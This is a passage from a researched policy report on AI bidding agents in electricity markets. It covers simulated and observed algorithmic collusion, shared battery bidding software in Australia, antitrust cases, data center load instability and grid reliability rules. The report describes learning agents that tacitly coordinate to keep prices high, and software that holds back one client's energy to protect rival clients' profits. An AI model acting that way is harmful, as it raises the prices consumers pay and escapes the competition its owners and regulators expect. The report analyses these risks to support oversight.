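It is unclear whether better algorithms prevent high prices. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents based on neural networks generally priced closer to the competitive level than Q-learning agents did. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, tested two of the same algorithms in a different simulated market and found high prices, even when the agents couldn't observe their rivals' prices. Buyers pay too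 much whether the agents have learned to collude or have failed to find their most profitable prices, but high prices caused by such a failure should last only until one rival installs a better optimiser. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit simpler ones.

Real markets also change constantly, but Fish and colleagues' results held up when they added noise, and in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, noise if anything made collusion worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), agents with automatically improved prompts continued to coordinate in new markets. But in Fish and colleagues' experiments, each agent could see what its rival had charged. Electricity bids are sealed, so an agent that sees a lower price can't easily tell whether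 a rival has undercut it or mild weather has reduced demand. Coordination should therefore be harder in electricity markets than in these pricing games.

### Which way would data centers push prices?

Data centers that colluded as buyers would try to lower the price of energy. One large buyer can sometimes do this alone, but two smaller ones may need to act together. Suppose two data centers each draw 200 MW in an hour when power costs $120 per MWh, and each megawatt of reduced demand lowers the price by 40 cents. Each site can pause 40 MW of work worth $220 per MWh. The table shows each site's power bill plus the value of its lost computing.

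| | Price per MWh | Site 1's cost | Site 2's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither site pauses work | $120 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Both pause 40 MW | $88 | $22,880 | $22,880 |
| Only site 1 pauses 40 MW | $104 | $25,440 | $20,800 |

Each site saves $1,120 an hour if both pause work, but it would save more if only the other paused. The incentives are the same as in the reserve example, except that a site cheats by running its jobs instead of undercutting. The other site can punish it by running at full power too, which returns the price to $120. Two hours of punishment would cost the cheating site $2,240, slightly more than the $2,080 it gained by cheating for one hour.

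Buyers' agents can learn to hold prices down, depending on the type of auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated two Q-learning buyers bidding repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. The average bid settled at 0.24 when the winner paid its own bid, but the buyers bid close to 1 when the winner paid the loser's bid. Electricity auctions with a single clearing price are more like the second design, because a buyer's own bid seldom determines what it pays. This is less reassuring for a very large data center, because its own bid can set the price, as its fine-tuning bid did in an earlier example. The buyers in Lotfi and colleagues' auction, which also had a single clearing price, didn't hold the price down at all.

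Data centers that sell demand response or reserves would gain from higher prices for those services. If only a few sites and batteries can provide a service at short notice, their agents could coordinate more easily than those of thousands of energy buyers.

The owners' contracts could make collusion harder. A site that is selling back energy it bought in advance benefits from a high real-time price, while a neighbour that buys everything in real time benefits from a low one. Two such sites have no reason to push the price in the same direction, and their positions may change from day to day.

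### What a test on data centers would need

No published experiment appears to have put several learning agents representing data centers in the same electricity market. Brenner and colleagues modelled only one strategic buyer or bidder, as did Figini and Paolone.

A convincing test would need several agents from separate training runs, each with its own jobs, deadlines and power contracts, on a grid where demand and line limits change. It would also need two benchmark prices, one where every site is a price-taker and one where each site uses its market power independently. Only a price effect beyond the second benchmark would suggest collusion. Researchers could then force an agent to deviate from its usual bids in both directions, calculate the most profitable deviation, and match each agent with others it had not trained with.

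Postponed work would complicate the punishment test. If one data center stops pausing jobs, a colluding rival would punish it by running at full power. But a rival that has been pausing jobs for hours will run at full power anyway to clear its backlog, and the two responses look identical on a meter. To tell them apart, researchers would have to rerun the same hours with the same backlog, but with the first data center still pausing jobs, and see whether the rival still increases its load.

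## What happens when competitors use the same bidding software?

Competitors that use the same bidding software tend to submit bids that move together, and the software may hold back one client's equipment when running it would cost another client money. Separate learning agents must learn through repeated auctions that competing hard lowers their profits, whereas a shared supplier's program already bids for several rivals. The best evidence comes from grid batteries in Australia, where every large battery uses some kind of bidding platform, according to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*.

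### How a shared supplier can raise prices

A supplier may give all its clients the same forecasts and default settings. If the forecast shows a shortage at 7 p.m., each client's software saves more battery energy for 7 p.m. and asks a higher price to sell any of it earlier. The bids rise together even if each client's software acts only in that client's interest. When clients use different suppliers, one supplier's overestimate of the shortage partly cancels another's underestimate.

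*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) models this effect. As fewer suppliers serve more of the market, the average price stays the same, but prices rise further in shortages and fall further in surpluses. Consumers lose overall because they use more power when it is scarce.

The software could also weigh one client's profit against another's. Suppose two rival owners each have a battery selling 80 MW at $150 per MWh, with another 20 MW held back at a higher price. The energy held back would be worth $100 per MWh later. If battery 1 sells its last 20 MW as well, the price falls to $144. Over an hour, the results are:

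- Battery 1 earns 20 × ($144 − $100) = $880 on the extra energy and loses 80 × $6 = $480 on the rest, for a net gain of $400.
- Battery 2 loses 80 × $6 = $480.

Battery 1's owner would want to sell the 20 MW, but software that maximised the two owners' combined profit would hold it back, because selling it would cost them $80 in total. The software would also hold it back if it counted each dollar of battery 2's profit as 84 cents or more.

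### What the Australian bids show

Eschenbaum studied 52 batteries in four regions of Australia's National Electricity Market from April 2025 to February 2026. Owners can revise the quantities in their bids for every five-minute interval. The public bid data don't include the name of the bidding software, so Eschenbaum inferred it from company filings, owners' statements and known pairings of batteries with software, linking 42 batteries to 11 suppliers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of these batteries and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10, together accounting for two-thirds of the capacity with a known supplier. Fluence had 63% of that capacity in New South Wales, and Tesla had 59% in Queensland.

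On July 1, 2025, the grid operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held, and how much each battery had held the day before. The table shows the correlation between pairs of batteries before and after this reform. A correlation of 1 means the two batteries moved together perfectly, and 0 means their movements were unrelated.

| Pair of batteries | Timing of bid changes, before | After | Level of bids, before | After |
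| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same supplier, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
| Same supplier, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 | 0.221 | 0.178 |
| Different suppliers, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.271 | 0.226 |
| Different suppliers, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.180 |

Batteries with the same supplier changed their bids at similar times even when they were in different regions, and they did so more after the reform. The result for bid levels is weaker. Same-supplier pairs in the same region bid about as similarly as before, and the gap between them and other pairs widened because the other pairs became less alike.

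The reform may also have helped batteries operate more efficiently. Eschenbaum found that a battery could have earned at least $1 more by changing its energy bid in 21.7% of sampled cases before the reform and 8.8% afterwards. Part of that fall could be seasonal, since the earlier period covers only April to June.

### Whose profit does the software protect?

Similar bids don't show that the software protects rival clients, because a shared forecast would produce them too. Eschenbaum therefore looked for cases where a battery passed up a profit and asked whether its rivals' losses would explain the choice. The test has four steps:

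1. Estimate what a battery's stored energy would be worth if it kept the energy for later.
2. Take 10%, 25% or 50% of the capacity that the battery had priced just above the market price, and reprice it low enough to sell.
3. Run economic dispatch again with every other bid unchanged, and calculate the new market price and the change in each battery's profit.
4. Find the weight on rival clients' profits that best explains why the battery didn't make the change.

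Eschenbaum calls this weight the conduct parameter. At 0, the software counts only the battery owner's profits, while at 1 it counts a dollar lost by a rival client the same as a dollar lost by the owner. In the example above, holding back the 20 MW makes sense only at a weight of about 0.83 or more.

The dispatch calculation used an open-source copy of the grid operator's software, whose prices typically differed from the real ones by 5 cents per MWh. The test covered 49,481 altered bids from 19 batteries between 4 and 10 p.m., when batteries have the most influence on prices. It included only batteries that used Tesla's or Fluence's software, because no other supplier served enough competing owners in one region.

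The result depended on the software supplier's share of the battery capacity priced close to the market price in each interval. For example, if 200 MW of batteries are priced near the market price and 80 MW of them use Fluence's Mosaic software, Fluence's share is 40%. At shares between about 30% and 70%, the best-fitting weight on rivals' profits was at least 0.75 and usually 1. Below 30%, rivals' profits explained almost nothing, although the test had enough data to detect an effect. Above 70%, one owner held most of the supplier's capacity, so there were too few rivals to test.

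Ownership records would not show this pattern, because when the supplier's share was between 30% and 70%, an average of 2.2 separate firms owned its near-margin batteries.

### How strong is the evidence?

Eschenbaum tested several innocent explanations for the altered bids, including that they looked profitable only in hindsight. The effect was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are accurate, and disappeared in bids submitted more than an hour ahead, which is evidence against that explanation.

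A lower price hurts every battery that is selling, so bids that seem to protect rival clients of the same software could do so by coincidence. To check, Eschenbaum replaced the rival clients with placebo groups of batteries that used other software but matched the real clients in number and capacity. None of the 500 placebo groups explained the bids as well as the real clients did.

This is strong evidence that the supplier matters, but weaker evidence that the software protects its clients' joint profit. Clients of one supplier bid alike, and that alone may make their losses line up more closely with the tested battery's missed profits. The placebo groups don't rule this out, because they matched the real groups in size but not in how closely their sales followed the tested battery's.

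Owners may also have costs that aren't in the study's data, such as those from warranty limits or contracts. For Fluence's batteries, a hidden cost of between $8 and $28 per MWh, depending on the supplier's share, would explain the bids equally well. Eschenbaum considers most of these figures too high because they exceed $11, the largest change in the study's estimates of stored energy's value when its numerical settings were varied. But that benchmark measures the precision of the calculation, so it doesn't show how much a warranty could cost an owner. The case against Tesla is stronger, since in two of its four ranges no fixed cost per MWh could explain the bids. Judging by the scale of the study's charts, even the best-fitting weights remove at most about 30% of the unexplained evidence.

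Eschenbaum estimates that this costs consumers about A$5.5 million a year, A$3.1 million from Tesla's software and A$2.4 million from Fluence's. The figure is based on the most profitable change each battery passed up. These changes would have lowered the price by an average of A$2.70 per MWh, and the price difference is multiplied by regional demand. The total is small for a market that serves most of Australia's population.

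Eschenbaum calls the figure conservative because it changes one battery's bid at a time and the battery fleet is growing. The study also leaves out six days of extreme prices. But a battery that sells more at 6 p.m. has less to sell at 8 p.m. The estimate includes the lower price at 6 but not the higher price that might follow, so the true cost could be smaller. This is one economist's study of two suppliers over eleven months, and nobody outside those companies has checked the result against the software.

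Batteries can lower prices overall even if shared bidding software prevents consumers from getting the full benefit. Vorrath (2026) reports in *Significant shift: Batteries are capping electricity prices* that Australian prices have fallen because battery capacity has nearly tripled and ownership of wind and solar farms has become more diverse.

### What the suppliers and the regulator say

Neither Tesla nor Fluence appears to have answered the study publicly, but both had already responded to the same concern. In March 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) was consulting on its rules for changing bids. It worried that software might treat several owners' batteries as "a single block".

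Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) denies that this happens. Fluence says that human traders set each battery's price bands and risk limits and can override the software. It also says that no two customers use Mosaic in the same way, and that the software bidding for one customer's battery has no information that another customer's battery exists. Fluence points to several days of very high prices in June 2025 as proof of human control, because many batteries changed their bids less often than usual. Eschenbaum's study excluded four June days for their extreme prices, so it provides little evidence about the periods when traders were most active.

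Keeping clients separate would stop the software from comparing their profits directly, but it might not prevent the same outcome. Suppose both batteries in the earlier example have always released their last 20 MW together, and the price has always fallen by $12. Software with data on only battery 1 could attribute the whole fall to that battery. It would then calculate that releasing the extra energy would earn 20 × ($138 − $100) = $760 but lose 80 × $12 = $960 on the rest. It would therefore hold the energy back, which would protect battery 2's profit even though nobody had instructed it to do so.

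Mosaic's settings include an assumption about how much a battery's sales move the price, but Fluence doesn't explain how customers or the software choose it. The example shows only that Fluence's description and Eschenbaum's result could both be true.

Tesla told the Australian government that worries about AI trading aren't specific to batteries, since gas plants bid in the same markets, and that ownership is becoming more diverse. Diverse ownership helps less if the new owners all choose the same software. In its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026), the Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer group, asked the regulator to monitor implicit collusion by AI bidders.

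The AER has so far issued guidance but no new rules. In its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026), published in August, it expects owners to make sure that bids sent through a shared supplier are independent and reflect their own equipment and commercial aims. Owners remain responsible for automated bids, and a supplier involved in a breach can be liable too. The bulletin has no legal force and doesn't mention Eschenbaum's study. The AER has postponed revising the underlying guideline until the timetable for a related market reform is settled.

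### Does antitrust law forbid sharing software?

US antitrust law doesn't forbid rivals from buying the same software. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and a software licence is an agreement between a company and its supplier, not between the company and its rivals. A plaintiff has to show something more, such as rivals passing confidential data through the supplier, or each signing up on the understanding that the others would too.

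The leading US dispute over shared pricing software concerns apartment rents. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and included features designed to limit rent cuts. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the case rests on a conventional legal theory that combining sensitive data from rivals with common pricing logic can weaken competition.

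RealPage settled in November 2025, and according to Rico (2025), it admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages. Under the terms the Justice Department (2025) described to the court, RealPage generally can't use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents. It can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.

A federal judge approved RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. Greystar, a large landlord, had won approval for its settlement in March. The court entered a final judgment covering LivCor, another landlord, by July 1, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). When RealPage settled, a class action in Tennessee and suits by state attorneys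 general were still under way.

Because these cases settled, they didn't establish whether RealPage's product was illegal. Lawyers disagree about how much the settlement changes. Taft's *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* tells landlords they can mostly carry on as before.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels over shared pricing software. A federal appeals court sided with the hotels, which had each bought a licence independently and could reject the recommended prices. The guests' appeal didn't rely on a claim that the hotels had pooled confidential data.

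The Australian battery owners look more like the hotels than like the landlords in the RealPage complaint. Nobody has shown that they agreed on anything or shared confidential data through Tesla or Fluence. Since July 2025, the most useful information about rivals' stored energy has been public. Much of the shared information would therefore remain available under a ban on using rivals' confidential data, and software could still learn from year-old data how prices respond when its clients' batteries move together. Australian law may reach further, because it also bans "concerted practices", which can include cooperation that falls short of an agreement.

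### When the software decides

A landlord who reviews each recommended rent can claim to have decided independently. The claim is weaker if the landlord accepts nearly all recommendations, and weaker still if the software applies them automatically. RealPage's settlement allows automatic acceptance only if users turn it on themselves, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.

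A bidding agent works like automatic acceptance that is always on, and Eschenbaum thinks battery owners are unlikely to override bids often. The AER considers software riskier if it sends bids to the grid operator without giving the owner a chance to check or change them.

Delegation makes it easier to prove that the supplier's software caused a price, because no human decision comes between them. But it doesn't by itself prove that the owners agreed with each other. The case for an agreement would be stronger with evidence that they gave the supplier control because their rivals had done the same, or kept the arrangement after learning that the software was giving up their profits to protect other clients. An owner might have little reason to complain about this if its own battery gained just as often when the software held back other clients' batteries.

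### Who would supply data centers?

Hardly anyone yet sells software that bids data center load, so there are no market shares to measure. Emerald AI, which works with NVIDIA, makes power-control software for data centers. If it or a rival added bidding, a data center might get the bidding software along with its processors, much as some Australian battery owners get the battery and its software from one company.

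Data centers could also share a bidder without choosing the same product. Several sites might use one scheduling entity in ERCOT, or let the autobidder that runs their on-site batteries manage their computing too.

If the two data centers from the section on collusion used the same supplier's bidding software, it could pause their flexible work without either site having to threaten the other with a price war. If only site 1 pauses its 40 MW of flexible work, its costs rise by $1,440 an hour and site 2 saves $3,200. Software working only for site 1 would keep the jobs running. Software that counted each dollar site 2 saves as at least 45 cents would pause them, and at about 81 cents it would pause work at both sites.

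A cloud company that owned both sites would make the same choice, but the law and the available evidence would be different.

| | One company with many sites | Many companies with one supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What ownership records show | One large buyer | Several independent buyers |
| Who bears the cost of pausing work | The company that gains from the lower price | Possibly a client that gains less than its rivals |
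| Position under antitrust law | The company may coordinate its own sites | Illegal if the companies agree, directly or through the supplier |
| Best available evidence | Simulations of a single strategic data center company | Eschenbaum's study of batteries |

Data centers may also bid less alike than batteries do, because their deadlines and customers can be very different. Batteries of the same size have similar reasons to charge at noon and sell in the evening. Opposing power contracts would limit a shared software supplier just as they limit separate agents.

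The 30% threshold isn't a safe limit for data centers. It comes from a single study and describes a share of the battery capacity close to the market price in one region, not of all electricity. A software supplier with a small share of US data centers could control most of the flexible load behind one full power line, especially in a cluster such as northern Virginia's Data Center Alley.

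## Can data centers that react to the same signals destabilise prices or the grid?

Data centers could destabilise prices if many of them reacted to each published price instead of submitting bids. Each site would respond to a price that the others were about to change, so together they would overcorrect. The evidence for this comes from models. But the largest sudden losses of data center load on working grids happened because protective equipment disconnected the sites after brief drops in voltage, which it would do even without a bidding agent.

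### How a delayed reaction makes price swings grow

Suppose the 200 MW site from the earlier examples pays the real-time price but submits no bids. Its agent runs all 60 MW of flexible work when power costs less than $61 per MWh, and none of it above $76. Across that $15 range, the site cuts an average of 4 MW for each $1 increase in price. The agent receives each price only when the grid operator publishes it, so the site's load in each five-minute interval depends on the price in the previous interval.

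Let k be the number of megawatts each site cuts per dollar, n the number of sites, and b the rise in price for each extra megawatt of demand. If the price is x dollars above its usual level in one interval, the sites cut knx megawatts in the next, which lowers the price by bknx. So

next deviation = −b × k × n × current deviation

The minus sign means that the price alternates between too high and too low. The table shows the effect of a one-off $10 rise, with b = $0.05 and k = 4.

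| Interval | One site | Five sites | Six sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |
| 1 | −$2 | −$10 | −$12 |
| 2 | +$0.40 | +$10 | +$14.40 |
| 3 | −$0.08 | −$10 | −$17.28 |

With one site, each price deviation is 0.2 times the size of the last, so the swings soon disappear. With six sites the factor is 1.2, and the swings grow until the sites have no more load to move. If each site can shift at most 60 MW in either direction, the six can shift 360 MW together, and the swings level off at $18.

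The threshold of five sites depends on the example's numbers. If each megawatt changed the price by 40 cents, as in the earlier example of two colluding buyers, a single site would multiply a deviation by 1.6. But a site that has already paused all its flexible work can't react to a further price rise. The danger is therefore greatest when supply is tight and the price is close to the level at which many sites pause. Sites that share bidding software are more likely to pause at the same price.

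Reacting more slowly reduces the swings. If each site moved only halfway to its target load in each interval, the six sites would turn the $10 rise into a $6 fall and then a 60-cent rise. Swings would die out with up to 14 sites. Limits on ramp rates, such as ERCOT's for provisional loads, can have a similar effect.

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter set out the general theory in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011). In their model, the grid operator doesn't know how consumers will respond to a price, so it relies on a demand forecast, and the consumers' reaction then makes the forecast wrong. As the ratio of consumers' price response to producers' rises, prices become more volatile and eventually unstable. In the six-site example, consumers cut 24 MW per dollar and generators add 20 MW per dollar, which gives the same ratio of 1.2.

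*The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) applies the idea to data centers that move computing between locations. It describes how a large fleet's moves change the flows on power lines, which changes the locational prices that guide its next move. The paper compares this with storage, which is known to narrow price differences when enough owners buy low and sell high. Narrower differences are normally a benefit, and become a problem only if the fleet keeps moving work towards a low price that its own demand has already eliminated.

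### Why bidding removes most of the delay

A bid curve gives the grid operator the site's reaction in advance. Economic dispatch then finds a price and a load that fit each other, and no one has to wait for the next interval. If something pushes the price up by $10, the deviation that remains is

$10 ÷ (1 + b × k × n)

This is $8.33 with one site and $4.55 with six. The same responsiveness that made the price unstable now stabilises it, and each additional site stabilises it further.

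Some delays remain because dispatch starts from meter readings that are already slightly old and the sites need several minutes to reach their new load. An agent can also bring back a delay by rewriting its bids after each price. If one expensive interval leads the agent to expect high prices all evening, it will see less benefit in delaying computing work, so it will raise its bids and stop cutting load when the grid most needs the cut.

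The operator also can't see from a five-minute bid curve how much work is waiting. Tang, Petra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demand bidding promotes large-scale user engagement and lowers power generation cost* that US bid formats may lack a way to guarantee a plant enough electricity over the whole day. They simulated a market that schedules 24 hours at once, so the calculation includes each plant's production target. The simulation used a synthetic 2,000-bus grid laid out like Texas's, with industrial plants that could each vary their load between 35 and 70 MW.

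In the simulation, generation costs fell as more chemical plants submitted bids, but each additional plant reduced costs by less because power lines reached capacity. The results support using bids to coordinate many large consumers. However, the simulation didn't include bidding agents that misstate their targets, and the chemical plants' output is easier to plan than a data center's.

### Synchronised pauses and the rebound

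Tang and colleagues also warn that consumers who respond to the same price may all cut too much and then create a new peak when they make up the lost production. For data centers, that peak could be larger than the original cut.

Suppose 20 of the example sites pause their flexible work from 5 to 8 p.m., cutting their combined load from 4,000 to 2,800 MW. At 8 p.m. the price drops below $61 and all 20 agents restart the work. Each site has a backlog to clear and can draw up to 250 MW, so their combined load jumps by 2,200 MW, almost twice the original cut, to 5,000 MW. If each extra megawatt raises the price by 5 cents, the 1,000 MW above normal load adds $50. If this takes the price back above $76, all 20 sites pause again.

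Bid curves would prevent the jump, since dispatch would restart work only until the price reached the sites' bids. But sites also react to shared signals other than prices. Large consumers in Texas all try to avoid the same four transmission peaks, and if enough of them cut load for the same three hours, the peak may move to the hour when they resume. Many sites could also restart at once when an emergency order ends, although the operator knows when that will be.

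No published measurement appears to show bitcoin miners or batteries causing a price cycle or a rebound peak of this kind. The closest evidence is Eschenbaum's finding that Australian batteries whose software came from the same supplier changed their bids at similar times. Those batteries bid into economic dispatch, so the finding shows synchronised decisions but not unstable prices.

### Power swings during training

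Some changes in data center load happen much faster than any market operates. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together, sometimes within a second.

Generators on a large grid also swing slightly against each other, like weights joined by springs, with each swing typically taking between half a second and ten seconds. If a data center's load pulses at the same rhythm, each pulse adds to the swing. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) lists these periodic changes in workload as one way a data center can set off or amplify a swing in the wider grid. Another is an unwanted interaction between the grid and the electronics that convert its power for the servers, which a data center can cause even when its own power system is stable.

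*Rented Oscillations* (2026) cites a real case in which sustained grid oscillations began at a data center in the area served by Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia.

Energy bids don't cause such swings, because the price cycle in the six-site example repeats every ten minutes, which is at least 60 times too slow. But a data center that sells regulation changes its load every few seconds, following the grid operator's signal. *A Dynamic Model and Stability Analysis of a Grid-Interactive Data Center* (2026) offers a way to study this case. It combines the motion of generators with a controller that responds to both grid frequency and the backlog of computing. These inputs can conflict after a long period of low frequency, when the grid may still need the site to use less power but the growing backlog pushes the controller to use more.

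### Sudden disconnection

Data centers also react to a shared signal outside the market, the grid's voltage. When a power line short-circuits, the voltage dips across a wide area until protective equipment isolates the line, normally within a fraction of a second. A data center's backup system may respond by switching the servers to batteries and then to generators to protect the computing. If many nearby sites do this together, the grid suddenly has far more generation than demand.

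On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load in Dominion's area disconnected this way. According to POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through*, an investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, found that all of that load was removed by customers' own protection systems rather than the utility's equipment. PJM reported a loss of similar size on February 17, 2025.

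The largest event so far occurred on July 22, 2026. Its timeline comes from preliminary findings by PJM and Dominion, published with Wharton (2026), *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:56:09 a.m. | A 230-kilovolt line fails and disconnects; automatic equipment reconnects it, and it disconnects again |
| 7:56:25 to 7:56:30 | Breakers at the two ends of the line try again and reopen |
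| 7:56:33 | Data centers drop 2,970 MW |
| 7:57:25 to 7:57:30 | The breakers make a last attempt and stay open |
| 7:57:40 | More data centers drop 1,099 MW |

Each attempt to reconnect the faulty line caused another voltage dip. Some backup systems count dips and switch a site to its generators after several in quick succession, which would fit the timing of the first loss. The second loss occurred because the first removed so much demand that the voltage rose too high, and other data centers disconnected in response.

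The net loss was about 3,800 MW, or 22% of the load in Dominion's area. Grid frequency, which is normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092. PJM cut generation and brought its power balance back within limits in nine minutes, and customers returned their load to the grid within half an hour. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. It said the protection had isolated the line correctly and that the data centers should have stayed connected.

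A second wave of disconnections can also start when load returns. In a simulation from *Dynamic Load Model for Data Centers with Pattern-Consistent Calibration* (2026), returning demand lowered the voltage again, which disconnected a more sensitive data center elsewhere on the grid.

Other grids have had similar losses. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) lists four in Ireland between 2022 and 2025, ranging from 74 to 387 MW. ERCOT has seen many since October 2022. According to *Large Load Development* (Henry), it is now looking for areas where a single disturbance could remove more than 3,200 MW of load and require special precautions. The July loss in Virginia exceeded 3,200 MW, but PJM is part of a much larger connected grid than ERCOT's, so the same loss changes its frequency less.

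### Which dangers come from bidding?

| Danger | How fast it develops | Would it exist without bidding agents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growing price swings | Minutes | Only if people or simpler software reacted to prices in the same way |
| Rebound after a pause | Minutes to hours | Yes, after emergency cuts or peak avoidance |
| Power swings in training | Seconds or less | Yes |
| Sudden disconnection | Seconds | Yes |

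The first danger comes from agents that react to prices without submitting bids. An agent that submits an honest bid curve and follows dispatch is much safer than one that watches the price and adjusts its load on its own.

Market decisions can still make the physical dangers worse. Suppose a company moves 500 MW of computing to northern Virginia because power there is cheap for an hour. If a line fails during that hour, the grid may lose 500 MW more load than it otherwise would. The company's power bill doesn't include this risk, so an agent that minimises the bill ignores it.

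Price reactions could also complicate recovery from a large loss of load. Prices would tend to fall after the loss, and flexible sites elsewhere would use more power. This helps at first, because demand is too low. But if the lost load returns half an hour later, the operator has to supply both the returning load and the extra demand.

### NERC's alert and draft standards

On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about computing loads on the grid. The *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that NERC had observed sudden load reductions and significant oscillations, which happened too quickly for operators to respond.

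The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. They should collect data on each site's protection settings, its maximum ramp rates and its plans for using generators in demand response. They should study what would happen if many sites dropped out at the same time, test new sites before full operation, install equipment that records disturbances, and set up direct communication with the sites. They should also review a site again if its use changes, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

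NERC's alert required grid companies to report by August 3 on their progress with seven actions, but the actions themselves aren't mandatory and NERC can't penalise a company for ignoring them. The alert doesn't mention bidding software, so a planner could follow all seven actions and still not know whether 20 data centers will restart at the same price.

Binding rules are on the way through a NERC programme called Project 2026-02. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file a first set of standards by December 31, according to Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update for ERCOT LLWG*. NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) names three new draft standards:

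- CLO-001 on connection, studies and modelling data
- CLO-002 on operational data and communications
- CLO-003 on protection and the monitoring of disturbances

The draft reliability standards passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. In November, NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal on these loads (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Texas RE, which oversees NERC's standards in Texas, estimated in *NERC Computational Load Standards* that FERC would approve the first set in early 2027.

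That first set of standards doesn't include a requirement for how large a voltage dip a data center must withstand. NERC expects to add one in 2027. Until then, its standards would give grid operators better information about the cause of the Virginia losses but wouldn't prohibit a repeat.

### ERCOT's ride-through rule

ERCOT already has a requirement of this kind. To "ride through" a disturbance means to stay connected until it passes. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved ERCOT's rule, NOGRR282, on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets these minimum times for large computing sites:

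| Voltage, as a share of normal | Minimum time connected |
| --- | --- |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | No limit |
| 80% to just under 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to just under 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to just under 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

ERCOT's rule lets a site use less power during a deep voltage dip, but the site must return to at least 90% of its earlier load within two seconds of the voltage recovering to above 90%. Each short circuit in the July 2026 event in Virginia lasted no more than three cycles of the grid's alternating current, or 0.05 seconds. A site under ERCOT's rule would have had to stay connected through any one of those dips.

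The rule also requires sites to stay connected through ordinary changes in frequency, but a site may cut its load if it has sold ERCOT a service that requires it to do so when the frequency changes. An investigator would therefore need to know what a site had sold to tell whether a drop in its load was a paid service or a violation.

Many older sites are exempt, including those already drawing power by November 14, 2025. They lose the exemption if they later undergo a major modification. ERCOT may also ask exempt sites that can't meet the standard to use less power at times, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). The exemption covers the sites involved in ERCOT's earlier events, so the rule mainly stops the problem from growing.

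A site that fails has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to propose a solution and 180 to carry it out, unless ERCOT allows longer. ERCOT can disconnect it immediately if it poses an imminent risk. Cryptocurrency miners and industrial consumers argued that ERCOT has no authority to impose such requirements on retail customers. The commission's vote was unanimous, but the dispute could end up in court (Webb, 2026, *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*).

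Neither NOGRR282 nor NERC's drafts limit how a site reacts to prices. ERCOT is separately working on a proposal to manage variations in large loads' power use, according to Henry.

### False prices and compromised controllers

An agent that acts on a price feed will also act on a false price, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty data feed. Suppose the real price is $50 per MWh but 20 of the example sites receive a price of $80. They would pause 1,200 MW of computing although the grid had plenty of power, and the real price would fall below $50.

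When a site submits bids, the grid operator has some protection because it calculates the price itself and can compare the site's load with the dispatch instructions it sent. This doesn't help much if an attacker has taken over the site's controller, because they could submit false bids or ignore dispatch. One compromised supplier could affect many sites at once, even if their owners are otherwise unconnected.

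An attacker might be able to disturb the grid without breaking into any computer system. *Rented Oscillations* models customers who rent computing and deliberately run it in a pattern that does this, possibly at several data centers in the same region. Operators often assume that the varied work of many customers evens out, but it wouldn't if customers coordinated in this way. The study doesn't document a real attack.

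NERC's draft registration rules cover companies that own or operate a site of at least 50 MW. A software supplier that sends power targets to many sites might count as neither an owner nor an operator. If it controlled 20 sites of 40 MW each, it could change demand by up to 800 MW without any of those sites falling under the new standards.

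## Would today's market surveillance notice?

Today's market surveillance would probably detect a scheme if the data center bids in its own name and the scheme resembles one that regulators have seen before, but probably not if the data center buys power through a utility and only changes when its computers run. Proving a scheme is harder than detecting it. According to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025), staff settled 11 investigations in the year to September 2025 and closed 17 without action, including one that concerned a demand response baseline.

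### From a bid to an investigation

Suppose the 200 MW site from the earlier examples offers its grid operator a suspicious 60 MW reduction. FERC typically receives a grid operator's market data within a week. By then, a bidding agent could have acted in about 2,000 more five-minute intervals.

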